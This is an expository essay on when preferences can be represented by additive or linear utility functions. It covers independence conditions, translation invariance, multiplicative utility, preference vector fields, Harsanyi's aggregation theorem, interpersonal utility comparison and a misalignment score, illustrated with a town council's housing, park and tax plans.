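4. 0.17 hectares, h + 50 homes, $200 tax

States 1 and 2 are equal by the second yardstick question. States 2 and 3 are equal because the first step is worth 50 homes. States 3 and 4 are equal by the first yardstick question, whose answer can't depend on housing. States 1 and 4 are therefore equal. They have the same tax, so tax doesn't affect the comparison, and the second step is also worth 50 homes. The theorem needs three features because this argument uses the third as an intermediary.

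The resulting functions are unique, except that we can add a constant to each and multiply them all by one positive number. So if Dev's utility is additive, his ranking alone implies that the first hectare is worth 5/3 as much to him as the second. This is consistent with Arrow's view that utility is not measurable, because raising e to the power of Dev's utility gives a score that isn't a sum but has the same ranking and different ratios between hectares.

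R. Duncan Luce and John Tukey proved a similar theorem algebraically in 1964. They were interested in measurement in psychology, where sensations can't be laid end to end like rods. In later versions, two conditions replace continuity. Roughly, if one level of a feature is too much to balance a trade and another is too little, some level will balance it, and enough equal steps will cover any distance. Wakker proved that this approach yields the more general theorem.

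In 1968 W. M. Gorman showed that some independence conditions follow from others, so fewer need to be checked. If the trade-off between housing and parks never depends on tax, and the trade-off between parks and tax never depends on housing, then the trade-off between housing and tax can't depend on parks. With six features, checking five well-chosen pairs is enough.

Some of the conditions are hard to test. No finite set of answers can contradict continuity on its own, so economists often call it a technical assumption. Wakker objects that continuity can have empirical content when combined with the other conditions, because a set of answers may be consistent with each condition separately and still contradict them jointly. He finds it "very bothersome" that the exact content is usually unclear. Exact conditions for a finite set of options exist, but they form an infinite sequence, so with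 real data it is easier to have a computer search for an additive function that fits the answers.

The theorem also assumes that every combination of levels is possible, but few towns have a site for both 500 homes and five hectares of park. Wakker (1993), in *Additive representations on rank-ordered sets II. The topological approach*, warns that the theory works differently when some combinations are missing and that earlier writers underestimated the difficulty.

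### Two features

When only two features matter, independence is too weak to ensure that the formula fits. It requires little more than that a person who prefers more parks to fewer does so at every level of housing, and that a person who prefers more housing to less does so for any number of parks.

Consider Eva, who cares about housing and parks and likes them in balance. Her utility is housing + parks + whichever of the two is smaller. She always wants more of both, so she passes. She is also indifferent between (4, 1) and (2, 2), which both score 6, and between (2, 4) and (6, 1), which both score 8. If her utility were a sum of a housing function h and a parks function p, we would have

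h(4) + p(1) = h(2) + p(2) and h(2) + p(4) = h(6) + p(1).

Adding the two equations and cancelling what appears on both sides leaves h(4) + p(4) = h(6) + p(2), so she would have to be indifferent between (4, 4) and (6, 2). But they score 12 and 10, so no additive function fits her preferences, however curved h and p are.

Eva's preferences violate the *Thomsen condition*, which Wakker's two-feature theorem requires in addition to independence and continuity. Triple cancellation, in which three comparisons together settle a fourth, can replace both independence and the Thomsen condition.

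We can picture Debreu's proof geometrically by drawing housing levels as vertical lines and parks levels as horizontal ones, then adding the indifference curves. If utility is additive, we can stretch the two axes until the curves are also straight and parallel, giving three families of parallel lines. No stretching of the axes makes Eva's indifference curves straight and parallel.

Two formulas that look equally unlike a sum turn out differently:

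- The utility min(x, y) fits someone counting complete pairs of shoes, with x left shoes and y right ones. It already fails independence. With one right shoe, a third left shoe is worthless, while with five it completes another pair.
- The product xy passes as long as both numbers are positive. The logarithm of xy is log x + log y, and taking logarithms doesn't change which of two products is larger.

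So with tax fixed, Cara's preferences over housing and parks are additive if every plan has some of each. They aren't additive if a plan can have no park, because housing is then worth nothing to her. Her answers to the council's $200 offer show that they also aren't additive once tax is included as a feature. Whether preferences are additive depends on which features are included as well as on the person.

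### From additive to linear

Dev passes every test so far, but no weight on parks fits his preferences. He prefers three hectares of park to two, but when two hectares are added to each option, he prefers four to five. This violates *translation invariance*, the condition that adding the same vector to both options never changes which is better. Unlike independence, which covers only features on which the two options agree, translation invariance also covers features on which they differ.

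If an agent's preferences are complete, transitive, continuous and translation-invariant, some weight vector w represents them, so that the agent prefers x to y exactly when w·x is greater than w·y. David Blackwell and M. A. Girshick published a version of this theorem in 1954, and Trockel's *An Alternative Proof for the Linear Utility Representation Theorem* (1992) gives a short proof of a more general version. One proof, which assumes the agent is not indifferent between all states, goes as follows.

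1. Subtracting y from both options shows that x is better than y exactly when the change x − y is better than no change. So we only need to know which changes are improvements, meaning better than the zero vector.
2. Two improvements d and e add up to an improvement. Since d is better than zero, d + e is better than e, which is better than zero.
3. Half of an improvement is an improvement. If it were not, adding two halves could not produce one. Together with step 2 this covers a dense set of multiples, and continuity fills in the rest.
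4. By continuity, any change close enough to an improvement is also an improvement. The improvements therefore form an *open convex cone*, a wedge that starts at zero, excludes its own boundary, and includes the straight line between any two of its points.
5. Zero is not in the cone, so there is a plane through zero with the whole cone on one side. Let w be an arrow at right angles to the plane, pointing to the cone's side. Then w·d is positive for every improvement d.
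6. The cone fills its side of the plane. Suppose some d on that side were not an improvement. If d made things worse, −d would be an improvement on the wrong side. If the agent were indifferent to d, subtracting a tiny piece of some improvement would produce a change for the worse that was still on the cone's side, and its opposite would again be an improvement on the wrong side.

The weights are unique up to a positive factor, as they were for Ana.

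Much weaker assumptions are enough. In *A note on linear utility*, Induráin-Eraso and Candeal-Haro (1995) weaken continuity to a one-sided form. In *Continuous Linear Representability of Binary Relations*, Neuefeind and Trockel don't assume completeness or transitivity. They assume translation invariance, one-sided continuity at a single point, and at least one strict preference. They also assume that replacing an option with one the agent finds equally good never changes a strict preference. Neuefeind and Trockel prove that these conditions rule out cyclic preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A, though this isn't obvious.

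Their proof starts from the changes to which the agent is indifferent. These form a flat space through zero. Every other direction is an improvement or its opposite. If two or more independent directions were left over, we could rotate an improvement gradually into its own opposite without ever passing through indifference, which continuity forbids. Only one direction can be left over, so the flat space is a hyperplane and the leftover direction gives the weights. (The coordinates can also be the utilities of different people, which makes the theorem a relative of Harsanyi's theorem on social welfare.)

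This makes translation invariance a much stronger assumption than it looks. It implies nearly everything controversial about the linear formula, and can even partly replace transitivity as an assumption. A single reversal like Dev's is enough to refute it in a particular case.

*Spherical preferences* (2019) weakens this condition by requiring the ranking of two options to survive an addition only if the addition is at right angles to both, wherever one places the origin. With continuity, the indifference curves must then be either flat or spheres around a single centre, with preference rising or falling steadily along every ray from that centre. Burt's people, whose satisfaction falls with the square of the distance from an ideal, fit the spherical case if they care equally about every dimension. Dev fits neither case, because he has an ideal amount of park but no ideal amount of housing.

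Another variation replaces adding with multiplying. If an agent's ranking of two options stays the same after any proportional change to both, such as doubling the parks in each, the theorem applies to the logarithms of the features, and utility is a weighted sum of those logarithms. Economists usually write this as a product of powers, such as housing² × parks³, and call it a Cobb–Douglas utility. Neuefeind and Trockel mention this version of their result. The weights then apply to percentage changes, so a tenth hectare of parks is worth much less than a second.

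### Gambles

The theorems so far concern states that are certain to occur. Now suppose the council, with tax fixed at $100, offers two coin tosses. One gives either (5, 5) or (1, 1), so housing and parks are both high or both low. The other gives either (5, 1) or (1, 5). In both tosses, housing has an even chance of being 5 or 1, and so do parks. The tosses differ only in which level of housing is paired with which level of parks.

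| | (5, 5) or (1, 1) | (5, 1) or (1, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's expected utility | 14 | 14 |
| Dev's expected utility | 1 | 1 |
| Cara's expected utility | 12 | 4 |

Ana and Dev are indifferent, and Cara strongly prefers the first. Peter Fishburn used this indifference to define independence under risk in *Independence in Utility Theory with Whole Product Sets* (1965). An agent satisfies *additive independence* if only the separate odds for each feature matter to her. Fishburn showed that if such an agent maximises expected utility, her utility is additive. He also observed that most procedures for rating people and products rely on some such condition, often unstated.

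The proof for two features takes only a few lines. Call the worst levels x₀ and y₀, and set u(x₀, y₀) to zero. Indifference between an even chance of (x, y) or (x₀, y₀) and an even chance of (x, y₀) or (x₀, y) means that

u(x, y) + u(x₀, y₀) = u(x, y₀) + u(x₀, y).

The second term is zero, so u(x, y) is a function of x alone plus a function of y alone.

Additive independence is a stronger condition than preferential independence. Farid's utility, leaving tax aside, is √(housing + parks). When nothing is uncertain, he ranks plans as someone with weights of (1, 1) would. But his expected utility is about 2.29 for the first toss and about 2.45 for the second, because the second can't leave the town short of both. *Multiattribute Utility Functions Satisfying Mutual Preferential Independence* derives the general form of such utilities. Many of them share any given additive ranking when outcomes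 are certain. A survey without questions about risk therefore can't show that a person's utility is additive under risk, even if a weighted sum predicts every answer.

Decision analysts have a weaker condition for cases like Cara's. Keeney introduced it in 1971, in *Utility Independence and Preferences for Multiattributed Consequences*. A feature is *utility independent* if the agent's ranking of gambles on that feature alone doesn't depend on where the others are fixed. If this holds for every group of features, the utility is either additive or *multiplicative*, a form that Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out in their 1976 textbook:

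1 + ku = (1 + kk₁u₁)(1 + kk₂u₂) … (1 + kkₙuₙ).

Each uᵢ is a local function on the usual scale from 0 to 1. Each kᵢ is the utility of having that feature at its best and all others at their worst, so it serves as a swing weight. The kᵢ no longer have to add up to 1, because the constant k keeps the overall utility at 1 when every feature is at its best. When the kᵢ do add up to 1, the formula becomes an ordinary weighted sum.

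Take Cara's preferences over housing and parks, each between 1 and 5. Moving housing alone from worst to best raises the product from 1 to 5, a sixth of the rise from 1 to 25, and the same goes for parks. Her utility is therefore

(1/6)u₁ + (1/6)u₂ + (2/3)u₁u₂.

Two thirds of what she could gain depends on having both. Swing weighting would find her two swings equally good and, after dividing by the total, report weights of 0.5 and 0.5. That division would hide the fact that the utilities of the two swings don't add up to 1. If each swing had a utility of 0.7 instead, the last term would be −0.4, and the features would be substitutes.

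Keeney's *Multiplicative Utility Functions* (1974) makes the conditions practical to check. The number of assumptions equals the number of features, and each involves only a trade-off between two features or gambles on one. The paper describes a six-feature application to the development of Mexico City's airport. But the multiplicative form has a single constant for all interactions. For Cara, housing interacts with parks but tax interacts with neither, so the form can't represent her preferences once tax is included.

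If the factor containing one feature becomes negative, the agent's preferences about the other features reverse. Fishburn and Keeney's *Generalized Utility Independence and Some Implications* (1975) proves that if utility is unbounded in both directions and takes an additive, multiplicative or related form, either some preferences reverse or utility is additive.

For an agent who maximises expected utility, linear utility requires not only additive independence but also that the agent be *risk neutral* in every feature, valuing a gamble only by its average, as Ana does. Dev is not risk neutral, because he would much rather have three hectares for certain than an even chance of one or five, which also averages three. If linear weights for heart transplant outcomes also applied to gambles, an even chance of 5 or 21 years of life per donor heart would be just as good as 13 years for certain.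 A participant could easily accept the weights as a summary of her priorities without accepting that these two options are equally good.

Expected utility comes from the same linear theorem. Neuefeind and Trockel let the vectors be lotteries, where each entry is the probability of one outcome. Linearity then applies to the probabilities, not to the features of the outcomes.

### How far richer features help

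One way to guarantee a linear fit is to make a person's utility the only feature. Another, which works for any finite set of states, is to give each state its own feature, equal to 1 in that state and 0 in every other. The weights are then the utilities of the states. With features "is plan A", "is plan B" and "is plan C", Cara has linear utility with weights (5, 3, −1). These weights reproduce all her preferences among the three plans, but they can't be used to predict what she would think of a fourth.

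The strength of the evidence from a good fit depends on the number of features relative to the number of options. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026) give a minimal example in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, a study of how AI models' responses are scored. Three options have the values 0, 1 and 2 on a single feature. A positive weight ranks them 2, 1, 0 and a negative weight ranks them 0, 1, 2. The other four of the six possible strict rankings are unavailable, because the middle option can never come first or last.

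Adding the square of the feature as a second feature solves the problem. The options become (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 4), and weights of (2.1, −1) give them scores of 0, 1.1 and 0.2. Each of the six possible rankings can now be produced by some choice of weights, so no single ranking of these options can be evidence against the formula.

Weights can produce every ranking if there is at most one more option than there are features and the options are not in a special position, such as three on a line. With more options, some rankings become impossible, and the share that weights can produce falls quickly. With three features and five options, weights can still produce 72 of the 120 rankings, so Nasipuri and colleagues slightly overstate the limit when they write that most rankings are unavailable. With three features and ten options, weights can produce at most 1,742 of about 3.6 million rankings.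 If a person's ranking of ten options fits three weights, that is strong evidence for the formula.

Nasipuri and colleagues keep the features as they are and give each option its own adjustment, called *slack*. In their example, a weight of 1 and a slack of 1.001 for the middle option produce scores of 0, 2.001 and 2, so the middle option comes first. Unlimited slack could produce any ranking even with a weight of zero, just as having one feature per state could. They therefore look for the smallest total slack that works, and they limit the size of the weights because scaling them up could otherwise make the required slack negligible by comparison. The total measures how far a set of preferences is from linear. Slack can't help with new options, because no one knows how much to give a response that hasn't been written yet, so only the weights carry over.

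Enriched features such as products and squares have a value for every new state, so they lead to predictions that can turn out wrong, unlike an indicator for a particular state. A fair test of the formula is to choose the features first, fit the weights to some of the agent's choices, and see how well they predict others.

### Weaker models

When independence fails, an analyst can add *interaction terms*, which are weights on products of features. Cara's preferences require only one. But an analyst who has six features and doesn't know which of them interact has to consider all 15 pairs, and so fit 21 weights instead of 6. Each participant in the heart transplant study answered about 40 questions, which is not many for fitting 21 weights.

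Other models represent preferences without numbers. McGeachie (2002), in *Utility Functions for Ceteris Paribus Preferences*, works with statements that apply when other things are equal, such as preferring a programming tutor who got an A in software engineering to one who did not. This statement ranks two tutors who are otherwise alike, but implies nothing about two who also differ in whether they have graduated or can work on Tuesdays. McGeachie's algorithm turns a set of such statements into a utility function consistent with them, though in the worst case its running time grows exponentially with the number of features.

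A *conditional preference network* is a diagram with an arrow from one feature to another whenever preferences about the second depend on the first, plus a small table of preferences for each feature. Another of Brafman and Domshlak's car buyers prefers a BMW to a Toyota if the mechanical inspection was good, but prefers the Toyota if it was bad, because the Toyota is cheaper to fix. Mileage doesn't affect either preference, so the network would have an arrow from inspection to brand but none from mileage to brand.

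A network with one arrow, from price to brand, is enough to derive the whole ranking of the buyer who wants cheap Toyotas and expensive BMWs. He ranks a cheap Toyota first, then a cheap BMW, an expensive BMW and finally an expensive Toyota. Additive utility can't represent this ranking. But a network can't express how much of one feature makes up for another. Ana's network would have no arrows and three entries (more homes, more parks, less tax), so it would leave most pairs of plans unranked.

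A model can also keep trade-off rates but let them vary. In *The Local Geometry of Multiattribute Tradeoff Preferences*, McGeachie (2007) treats a statement such as "colour is five times as important as price" as a constraint on the slope of a utility function. Utility must rise five times as fast in the direction of better colour as in the direction of better price. Such statements can have conditions and exceptions, so the rate may differ between outcomes. The ratio still depends on the units of colour and price, which is the usual problem with importance statements.

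A *preference vector field* extends this idea by putting an arrow at every point in the space of states. In *Using vector fields to visualise preferences and make them consistent* (MichaelA and JustinShovelain, 2020), each arrow shows the direction in which the agent would like to move from that point, and how strongly. If the agent has a smooth utility function, the function's slopes at each point determine the arrow there.

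| Agent | Arrow (housing, parks, tax) | What the arrow depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | (2, 3, −1) | nothing |
| Dev | (2, 6 − 2 × parks, −1) | each entry only on its own feature |
| Cara | (parks, housing, −1) | some entries on other features |

When utility is linear, its gradient is the same at every state and equals the weight vector. A smooth curved utility is almost linear near any one state, so fixed weights can work well for small changes even when they would be badly wrong for large ones.

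Some fields don't come from any utility function. Suppose a resident's arrow for housing and parks is (parks, −housing). From (1, 1), the council adds a unit of parks, then a unit of housing, then takes away the parks, then the housing. Adding up the arrows along the way, he values these four steps at −1, 2, 2 and −1, for a total gain of 2. But he is back where he started, and a utility function gives each point a single score, so the total would have to be 0. Mathematicians call this kind of rotation in a field *curl*. A smooth field over the whole space comes from a utility function exactly when, for every pair of features, the first entry changes with the second feature at the same rate as the second entry changes with the first feature. Both rates are 1 for Cara's housing and parks, but for this resident they are 1 and −1.

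MichaelA and JustinShovelain suggest removing the curl to recover a consistent utility function with as little change as possible, perhaps using a theorem from physics that splits a field into a part with curl and a part without. They had not implemented this, and had no precise method for estimating a whole field from a few known preferences. In a comment on the post, Vanessa Kosoy sketched a version for any number of dimensions, which looks for the utility function whose slopes are closest to the arrows. Linda Linsefors questioned the aim, arguing that if the points are states of the world, an agent can consistently want to keep moving, even in a circle. She argued that circling is inconsistent only if each point is a complete history of the world.

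## Several agents and one social state

Ana and Ben live in the same town, so the council needs a single ranking of the plans. The simplest way to get one is to add their scores. Plan A gets 11 + 4 = 15, plan B gets 15 − 6 = 9 and plan C gets 9 + 13 = 22, so C wins. We get the same totals if we first add the weight vectors (2, 3, −1) and (3, −1, −2) and then score the plans with the sum, (5, 2, −3). The council's utility is therefore also linear.

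In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for adding the utilities of a group's members, instead of multiplying them or looking only at whoever is worst off.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The theorem has three premises, all of them about gambles:

1. Each member ranks gambles by expected utility.
2. The group also ranks gambles by expected utility.
3. If every member is indifferent between two gambles, so is the group.

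It follows that the group's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities, plus a constant. The third premise is a weak form of the *Pareto principle*, and on its own it allows negative weights. Hänni (2023), in *Harsányi’s Utilitarian Theorem*, points out that a group that tries to minimize the sum of its members' utilities would satisfy it. To make every weight positive, we must also require that the group prefer any gamble that is better for someone and worse for nobody.

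*Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) proves the two-person case using an example about fruit. Ann and Bob both like bananas best and coconuts least. Let the group's utility be 0 if both get coconuts and 1 if both get bananas. The problem is to find the group's utility if Ann gets an apple and Bob gets a strawberry.

1. Consider two coin tosses. The first gives either an apple to Ann and a strawberry to Bob, or coconuts to both. The second gives either an apple to Ann and a coconut to Bob, or a coconut to Ann and a strawberry to Bob. Ann has an even chance of an apple or a coconut in both tosses, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry or a coconut. Both are indifferent, so the group is too.
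2. Two coconuts are worth 0 to the group. The utility of (apple, strawberry) must therefore equal the utility of (apple, coconut) plus the utility of (coconut, strawberry).
3. Suppose Ann finds an apple exactly as good as a probability *a* of a banana and a coconut otherwise. If Bob gets a coconut either way, he is indifferent too, so (apple, coconut) is worth *a* times as much to the group as (banana, coconut). In the same way, if Bob's probability for a strawberry is *b*, then (coconut, strawberry) is worth *b* times as much as (coconut, banana).

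The answer is therefore *pa* + *qb*, where *p* and *q* are the group's utilities for giving a banana to Ann alone and to Bob alone.

Step 1 uses the same pair of coin tosses as Fishburn's additive independence, with people in place of features. The argument works less well for features than for people. The essay *Harsanyi's trick* applies it to packages with features such as remoteness, and finds that the ranking of packages would then depend on an arbitrary convention for measuring remoteness. Distance and the square of distance put places in the same order, but value can't be linear in both. Utility scales avoid this problem because they are constructed from choices between gambles, so that an even chance of 0 or 10 units of a person's utility is as good for that person as a certain 5. Miles aren't constructed this way, so the same need not hold for them.

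For linear agents the theorem has a simple geometric meaning. Ana and Ben value a gamble only by its average plan. By the third premise the group must do the same, so its utility is linear too. Suppose the council considers 700 more homes, one hectare less of park and $1,100 more tax, a change of (7, −1, 11). Ana values it at 14 − 3 − 11 = 0 and Ben at 21 + 1 − 22 = 0. The summed weights also give 35 − 2 − 33 = 0. A council with weights of (1, 1, −1) would value the change at −5 and oppose it, although Ana and Ben are both indifferent. Hänni proves the general case this way, using vectors with one entry for each outcome. If the group's vector is not a combination of its members' vectors and a constant, then moving in some direction changes the group's utility but no member's.

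Plan A can never win under a weighted sum. If we multiply Ana's weights by m and leave Ben's alone, the totals are 11m + 4 for A, 15m − 6 for B and 9m + 13 for C. C wins when m is below 19/6 (about 3.17), and B wins when it is above. A is the second choice of both residents, but both would prefer a lottery with a 40 per cent chance of B and a 60 per cent chance of C. The lottery is worth 11.4 to Ana and 5.4 to Ben, while A is worth 11 to Ana and 4 to Ben.

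The theorem also assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities. If Ana is sure that a planned motorway will go ahead and Ben is sure that it won't, they may support the same scheme for incompatible reasons, and it is unclear why the council should defer to them. Philippe Mongin showed in the 1990s that a group whose members differ in both beliefs and tastes can't satisfy both the Pareto condition and expected utility theory, as *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024) recounts. One response is to let the weights change over time. *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* describes a proposal by Andrew Critch in which a single AI system serves several people and gives more weight in its later decisions to those who better predict its observations.

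### Comparing utilities between people

Multiplying all of Ana's weights by four leaves her own ranking unchanged, but the sum with Ben's becomes (11, 11, −6). The plans now score 48, 54 and 49, so B wins. The council's choice depends on the lengths of the members' vectors. Harsanyi's theorem implies that some weights exist, but it doesn't settle which lengths to use. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that we can build any weights into the members' scales, because the unit of each scale is arbitrary.

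To choose the lengths, we have to compare one person's differences in utility with another's. A hectare of park is worth 3 to Ana, and a hundred homes are worth 3 to Ben. Adding their vectors as they stand assumes that these two gains are equally large. We don't need to know whether Ana is better off than Ben overall, because adding a constant to all her scores raises every plan's total by the same amount.

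In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves separates this problem from another. Even if we could compare well-being between people, Harsanyi's premises would still allow the group to count Ana's well-being twice and Ben's once, so they lead at most to weighted utilitarianism. The second problem arises even for one person. Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that the utility in the theorem only describes how a person ranks gambles, and that well-being might be some curved function of it. The theorem would then not show that the group should add up well-being.

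Farid's utility is √(housing + parks). When nothing is uncertain, weights of (1, 1) predict all his choices, so an analyst might add those weights to Ana's and Ben's. Under Harsanyi's theorem, the analyst would add the square root instead, and the council's utility would not be linear.

Harsanyi replied to Sen that refusing to call these utilities "welfare", while still using them to choose policies, was an elaborate camouflage. Greaves thinks the dispute is mostly about words, because before decision theory "well-being" had no meaning precise enough to settle whether one gain was twice as large as another, so Harsanyi was free to give it one. In *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) answer Sen by starting with an independent utilitarian ranking of outcomes that involve no risk. They show that any observer who satisfies Harsanyi's conditions must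 use a weighted version of the same sum. This reply is stronger, but it only helps people who already accept that such a ranking exists.

None of this gives the lengths of the vectors. The philosopher John Broome has suggested that comparisons between people come from the total, so that amounts of different people's good get their meaning from how much each contributes to the general good. Nebel, in an online comment, doubts this and tends to prefer an independent basis for comparing people. On Broome's view, the council could not know the lengths before deciding, because its judgement about the plans would determine them.

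### Ways of setting the lengths

The main proposals make something about each person's utility equal. The table shows how much each one multiplies Ana's weights by, relative to Ben's.

| What is equal for each person | Multiplier | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the weight vector | 1 | C |
| Value of $100 | 2 | C |
| Gap between best and worst, over all combinations of feature levels | 0.84 | C |
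| Standard deviation of scores over the three plans | 3.11 | C, narrowly |
| Gap between best and worst of the three plans | 3.17 | B and C tie |

Giving every vector the same length makes each agent's influence depend on the units used to measure the features. With the current units, it doesn't change Ana's and Ben's relative influence, because both vectors have length √14. But if the surveyor records parks in tenths of a hectare, Ana's vector becomes (2, 0.3, −1) and Ben's becomes (3, −0.1, −2). Ben's vector is now 1.6 times as long as Ana's, so equalising their lengths gives Ana more influence than before.

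Using money as the common measure makes $100 count the same for everyone, whatever units the other features are measured in. Ben dislikes a tax rise twice as much as Ana does, so this method halves his other weights relative to hers. If he dislikes the tax more because he is poorer, his poverty reduces his influence.

The third row uses the scale from the swing weighting example. Across all combinations in the original ranges, Ana's scores run from −1 to 24 and Ben's from −8 to 13. Anyone who averages canonical weights across people, as the heart transplant study did, makes the gap between the lowest and highest scores the same for each person, whether or not they intend to compare utilities.

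Owen Cotton-Barratt has argued for the fourth option, which requires a probability for each plan (the table treats all three as equally likely). One reason is that it discourages exaggeration. When everyone's scores run from 0 to 1, a person can gain influence by rating every acceptable plan 1 and the rest 0. This increases the spread of their scores, so dividing by the spread removes some of that influence.

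Economists call the third and fifth options *relative utilitarianism*, and Peitler and Schlag derive each from a set of axioms. Both sets require the group to use expected utility, to prefer whatever is better for someone and worse for nobody, and to ignore people's names. Peitler and Schlag prove that no rule can meet these requirements along with two further conditions: that preferences about options outside the menu don't matter, and that removing an option from the menu never changes the ranking of the rest. The two forms of relative utilitarianism differ in which of these two conditions they relax.

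Suppose the council scales each resident's utilities using the three plans on the menu. B and C tie, because each is one resident's favourite and the other's least favourite. The council then adds plan D, with 100 homes, no park and a $300 tax rise. D can't win, because both residents rank it below C. But Ana gives D a score of −1, which widens the range of her scores from 6 to 16, lowers her multiplier to about 1.19 and puts C ahead of B. Under the relaxed condition, an option is irrelevant only if each person values it the same as some lottery over the other options, which is true of plan A but not of D.

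Peitler and Schlag use an example by David Pearce to argue that information from outside the menu can matter. Four of five children prefer option x, which gives each of them 1,001 toys instead of the 1,000 they would get under y. The fifth child has a fatal illness, which y would cure. If we scale utilities by x and y alone, x wins by 4 to 1. If we also consider outcomes in which each of the other children dies, the extra toy adds almost nothing to their scaled utilities and y wins. This seems to me a strong argument against scaling by the menu alone.

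 Scaling by all possible outcomes handles the case better, but someone has to decide which outcomes count as possible.

### Agreement as an angle

The angle between two people's weight vectors roughly measures how much they agree. Its cosine is the vectors' dot product divided by the product of their lengths, so it doesn't depend on the lengths themselves. The cosine is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Ana's and Ben's vectors have a dot product of 6 − 3 + 2 = 5, so the cosine is 5/14, or about 0.36, and the angle is about 69 degrees.

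Ana and Ben rank the three plans in opposite orders, even though their positive cosine suggests mild agreement. The cosine treats every direction of change alike. If a proposed change were equally likely to point in any direction, they would disagree about whether it was an improvement 69 times out of 180, or 38 per cent of the time. But from plan B to A to C, housing rises and parks shrink at each step, and Ana and Ben differ most on this trade-off. If the plans differed only in housing and tax, they would agree unless a hundred homes cost each household between $150 and $200.

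The cosine also depends on units. Measuring parks in tenths of a hectare raises it to 0.98, and measuring them in tens of hectares lowers it to −0.91, even though neither person's preferences have changed. A measure based on the options avoids this problem. The correlation between Ana's and Ben's scores across the three plans is −0.99 in any units, though it would change if the council drew up different plans.

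### A misalignment score

Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents*, measure disagreement in a population that may include both people and AI systems. They divide life into "problem areas". In each area an agent has at most one goal, and a weight from 0 to 1 for how much the area matters to it. Each pair of goals has a conflict value c, also from 0 to 1, which is the probability that the two are incompatible. For a pair of agents with weights w₁ and w₂, the misalignment in one area is

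c × √(w₁w₂).

Averaging this over all pairs of agents, and then over all areas, gives the overall score.

In simulations where all goals conflict completely and all weights are 1, the misalignment score depends on how many goals there are and how evenly agents divide among them. With k equally popular goals, the score approaches (k − 1)/k, which is 0.5 for two goals and 0.75 for four. The number of problem areas does not affect it. Kierans and colleagues also report that reducing one group's weight to zero eliminates misalignment in that area. Their formula gives this result for two goals, but with four, the other three groups still conflict and the score falls only from 0.75 to about 0.375.

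Kierans and colleagues' first case study has a shopper, a retailer and the retailer's recommender system. When the shopper buys groceries, the three have compatible goals, and every conflict value is 0.1. When the shopper browses household goods late at night and wants to avoid impulse purchases, the shopper's conflict with the recommender is 0.9. The scores are 0.09 for food, 0.42 for household goods and 0.26 overall. Kierans and colleagues say these scores match intuition, but they chose the conflict values and weights themselves, so the match is weak evidence for the formula.

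The second case study involves autonomous vehicles and pedestrians in a driving simulator. There are eight problem areas, including hitting a pedestrian, running a red light and blocking the route. The vehicles' weights come from the simulator's penalties, and the researchers estimated the pedestrians' weights. Misalignment is highest when half the agents are vehicles, but even if the vehicles' and pedestrians' goals conflict completely, the formula gives a peak of only about 0.11. Pedestrian collisions alone would score 0.35, but the other seven areas lower the average because they matter little to pedestrians. A severe conflict can therefore look mild when it is averaged with many minor ones.

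When applied to the town, the score misses most of the disagreement. Ana and Ben both want more housing and less tax, so only parks produce conflict. Dividing their weights by 3 to fit the scale gives a score for parks of √(1 × 1/3), or 0.58, and an average of 0.19 over the three areas. Two agents with the same goals always score zero, even if one would give up 150 homes for a hectare of park and the other only ten. The cosine reflects such differences in trade-off rates. The misalignment score's advantages are that it works for goals that aren't amounts of anything and shows where agents agree and disagree.

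### Adding over features and adding over people

The council's total for plan C combines two kinds of addition.

| | Housing | Parks | Tax | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 0 | −1 | 9 |
| Ben | 15 | 0 | −2 | 13 |
| Both | 25 | 0 | −3 | 22 |

Burt shows with general weights that we get the same number whether we add along the rows first or down the columns first. But the two additions need different justifications. Adding along a row assumes that what a resident gains from one feature doesn't depend on the others. Adding the residents' totals requires something like Harsanyi's premises.

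Either can hold without the other. Cara's utility, housing × parks − tax, isn't additive over features, but the council can still add her scores to Ana's. The totals are 16, 18 and 8, so B wins. Conversely, a council could accept Ana's and Ben's linear scores and choose the plan whose lower score is highest. It would compare 4, −6 and 9 and choose C, without adding anything across people. (It would need to compare how well off they are, as well as how much they gain.)

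Suppose the features are Ana's and Ben's incomes, and each person's utility equals their own income. The utilities sum to 10 whether the incomes are (10, 0) or (5, 5), so the group is indifferent. This indifference depends as much on the utilities being linear as on adding them across people. If each person's utility is instead the square root of their income, the sum is about 3.16 for (10, 0) and 4.47 for (5, 5). The group now prefers equal incomes, even though utilities are still added, because an extra dollar adds more utility for whoever has less.

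Diminishing returns don't help someone who cares about equality of utility itself. In the linear case, a coin toss between (10, 0) and (0, 10) gives each person an expected 5, the same as a certain (5, 5). Both people are therefore indifferent, and Harsanyi's third premise requires the group to be indifferent too. An egalitarian may object that the toss is certain to end in inequality, and Greaves notes that this is a principled reason to reject the premise. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond attacked the second premise instead. Many people think tossing a coin for the ten is fairer than giving it to Ana. But a group that maximises expected utility can't prefer a lottery between two equally good outcomes to either outcome.

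### The cake objection

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, uses a similar case to argue that weighted sums are a poor way for agents to combine. In his example, Alice and Bob each have utility linear in their own amount of cake, and they want to form a single agent that maximises a weighted sum of their utilities. Whoever has the higher weight gets all the cake. If the weights are equal, the new agent is indifferent to how it divides the cake, and the smallest incentive could lead it to give everything to one of them. They could toss a coin to decide who gets the higher weight, but the loser would then have a strong reason to back out.

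Ngo thinks the underlying problem is that the merged agent can't respect Alice's and Bob's interests separately. They might want it to value fairness between them, but a weighted sum of their utilities can't express that. They also have to tell each other their utilities, and either could lie. Ngo would prefer them to agree on a procedure where each does best by following it honestly, such as one person cutting the cake and the other choosing a piece.

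One reply is that few agents have linear utility. If Alice and Bob divide ten cakes and both have square-root utilities, equal weights give them five each, and doubling Alice's weight gives her eight and Bob two. Small changes in the weights now lead to small changes in the division. But this reply changes Ngo's example, and anyone who makes it accepts that the linear formula is a bad description of agents who want a compromise.

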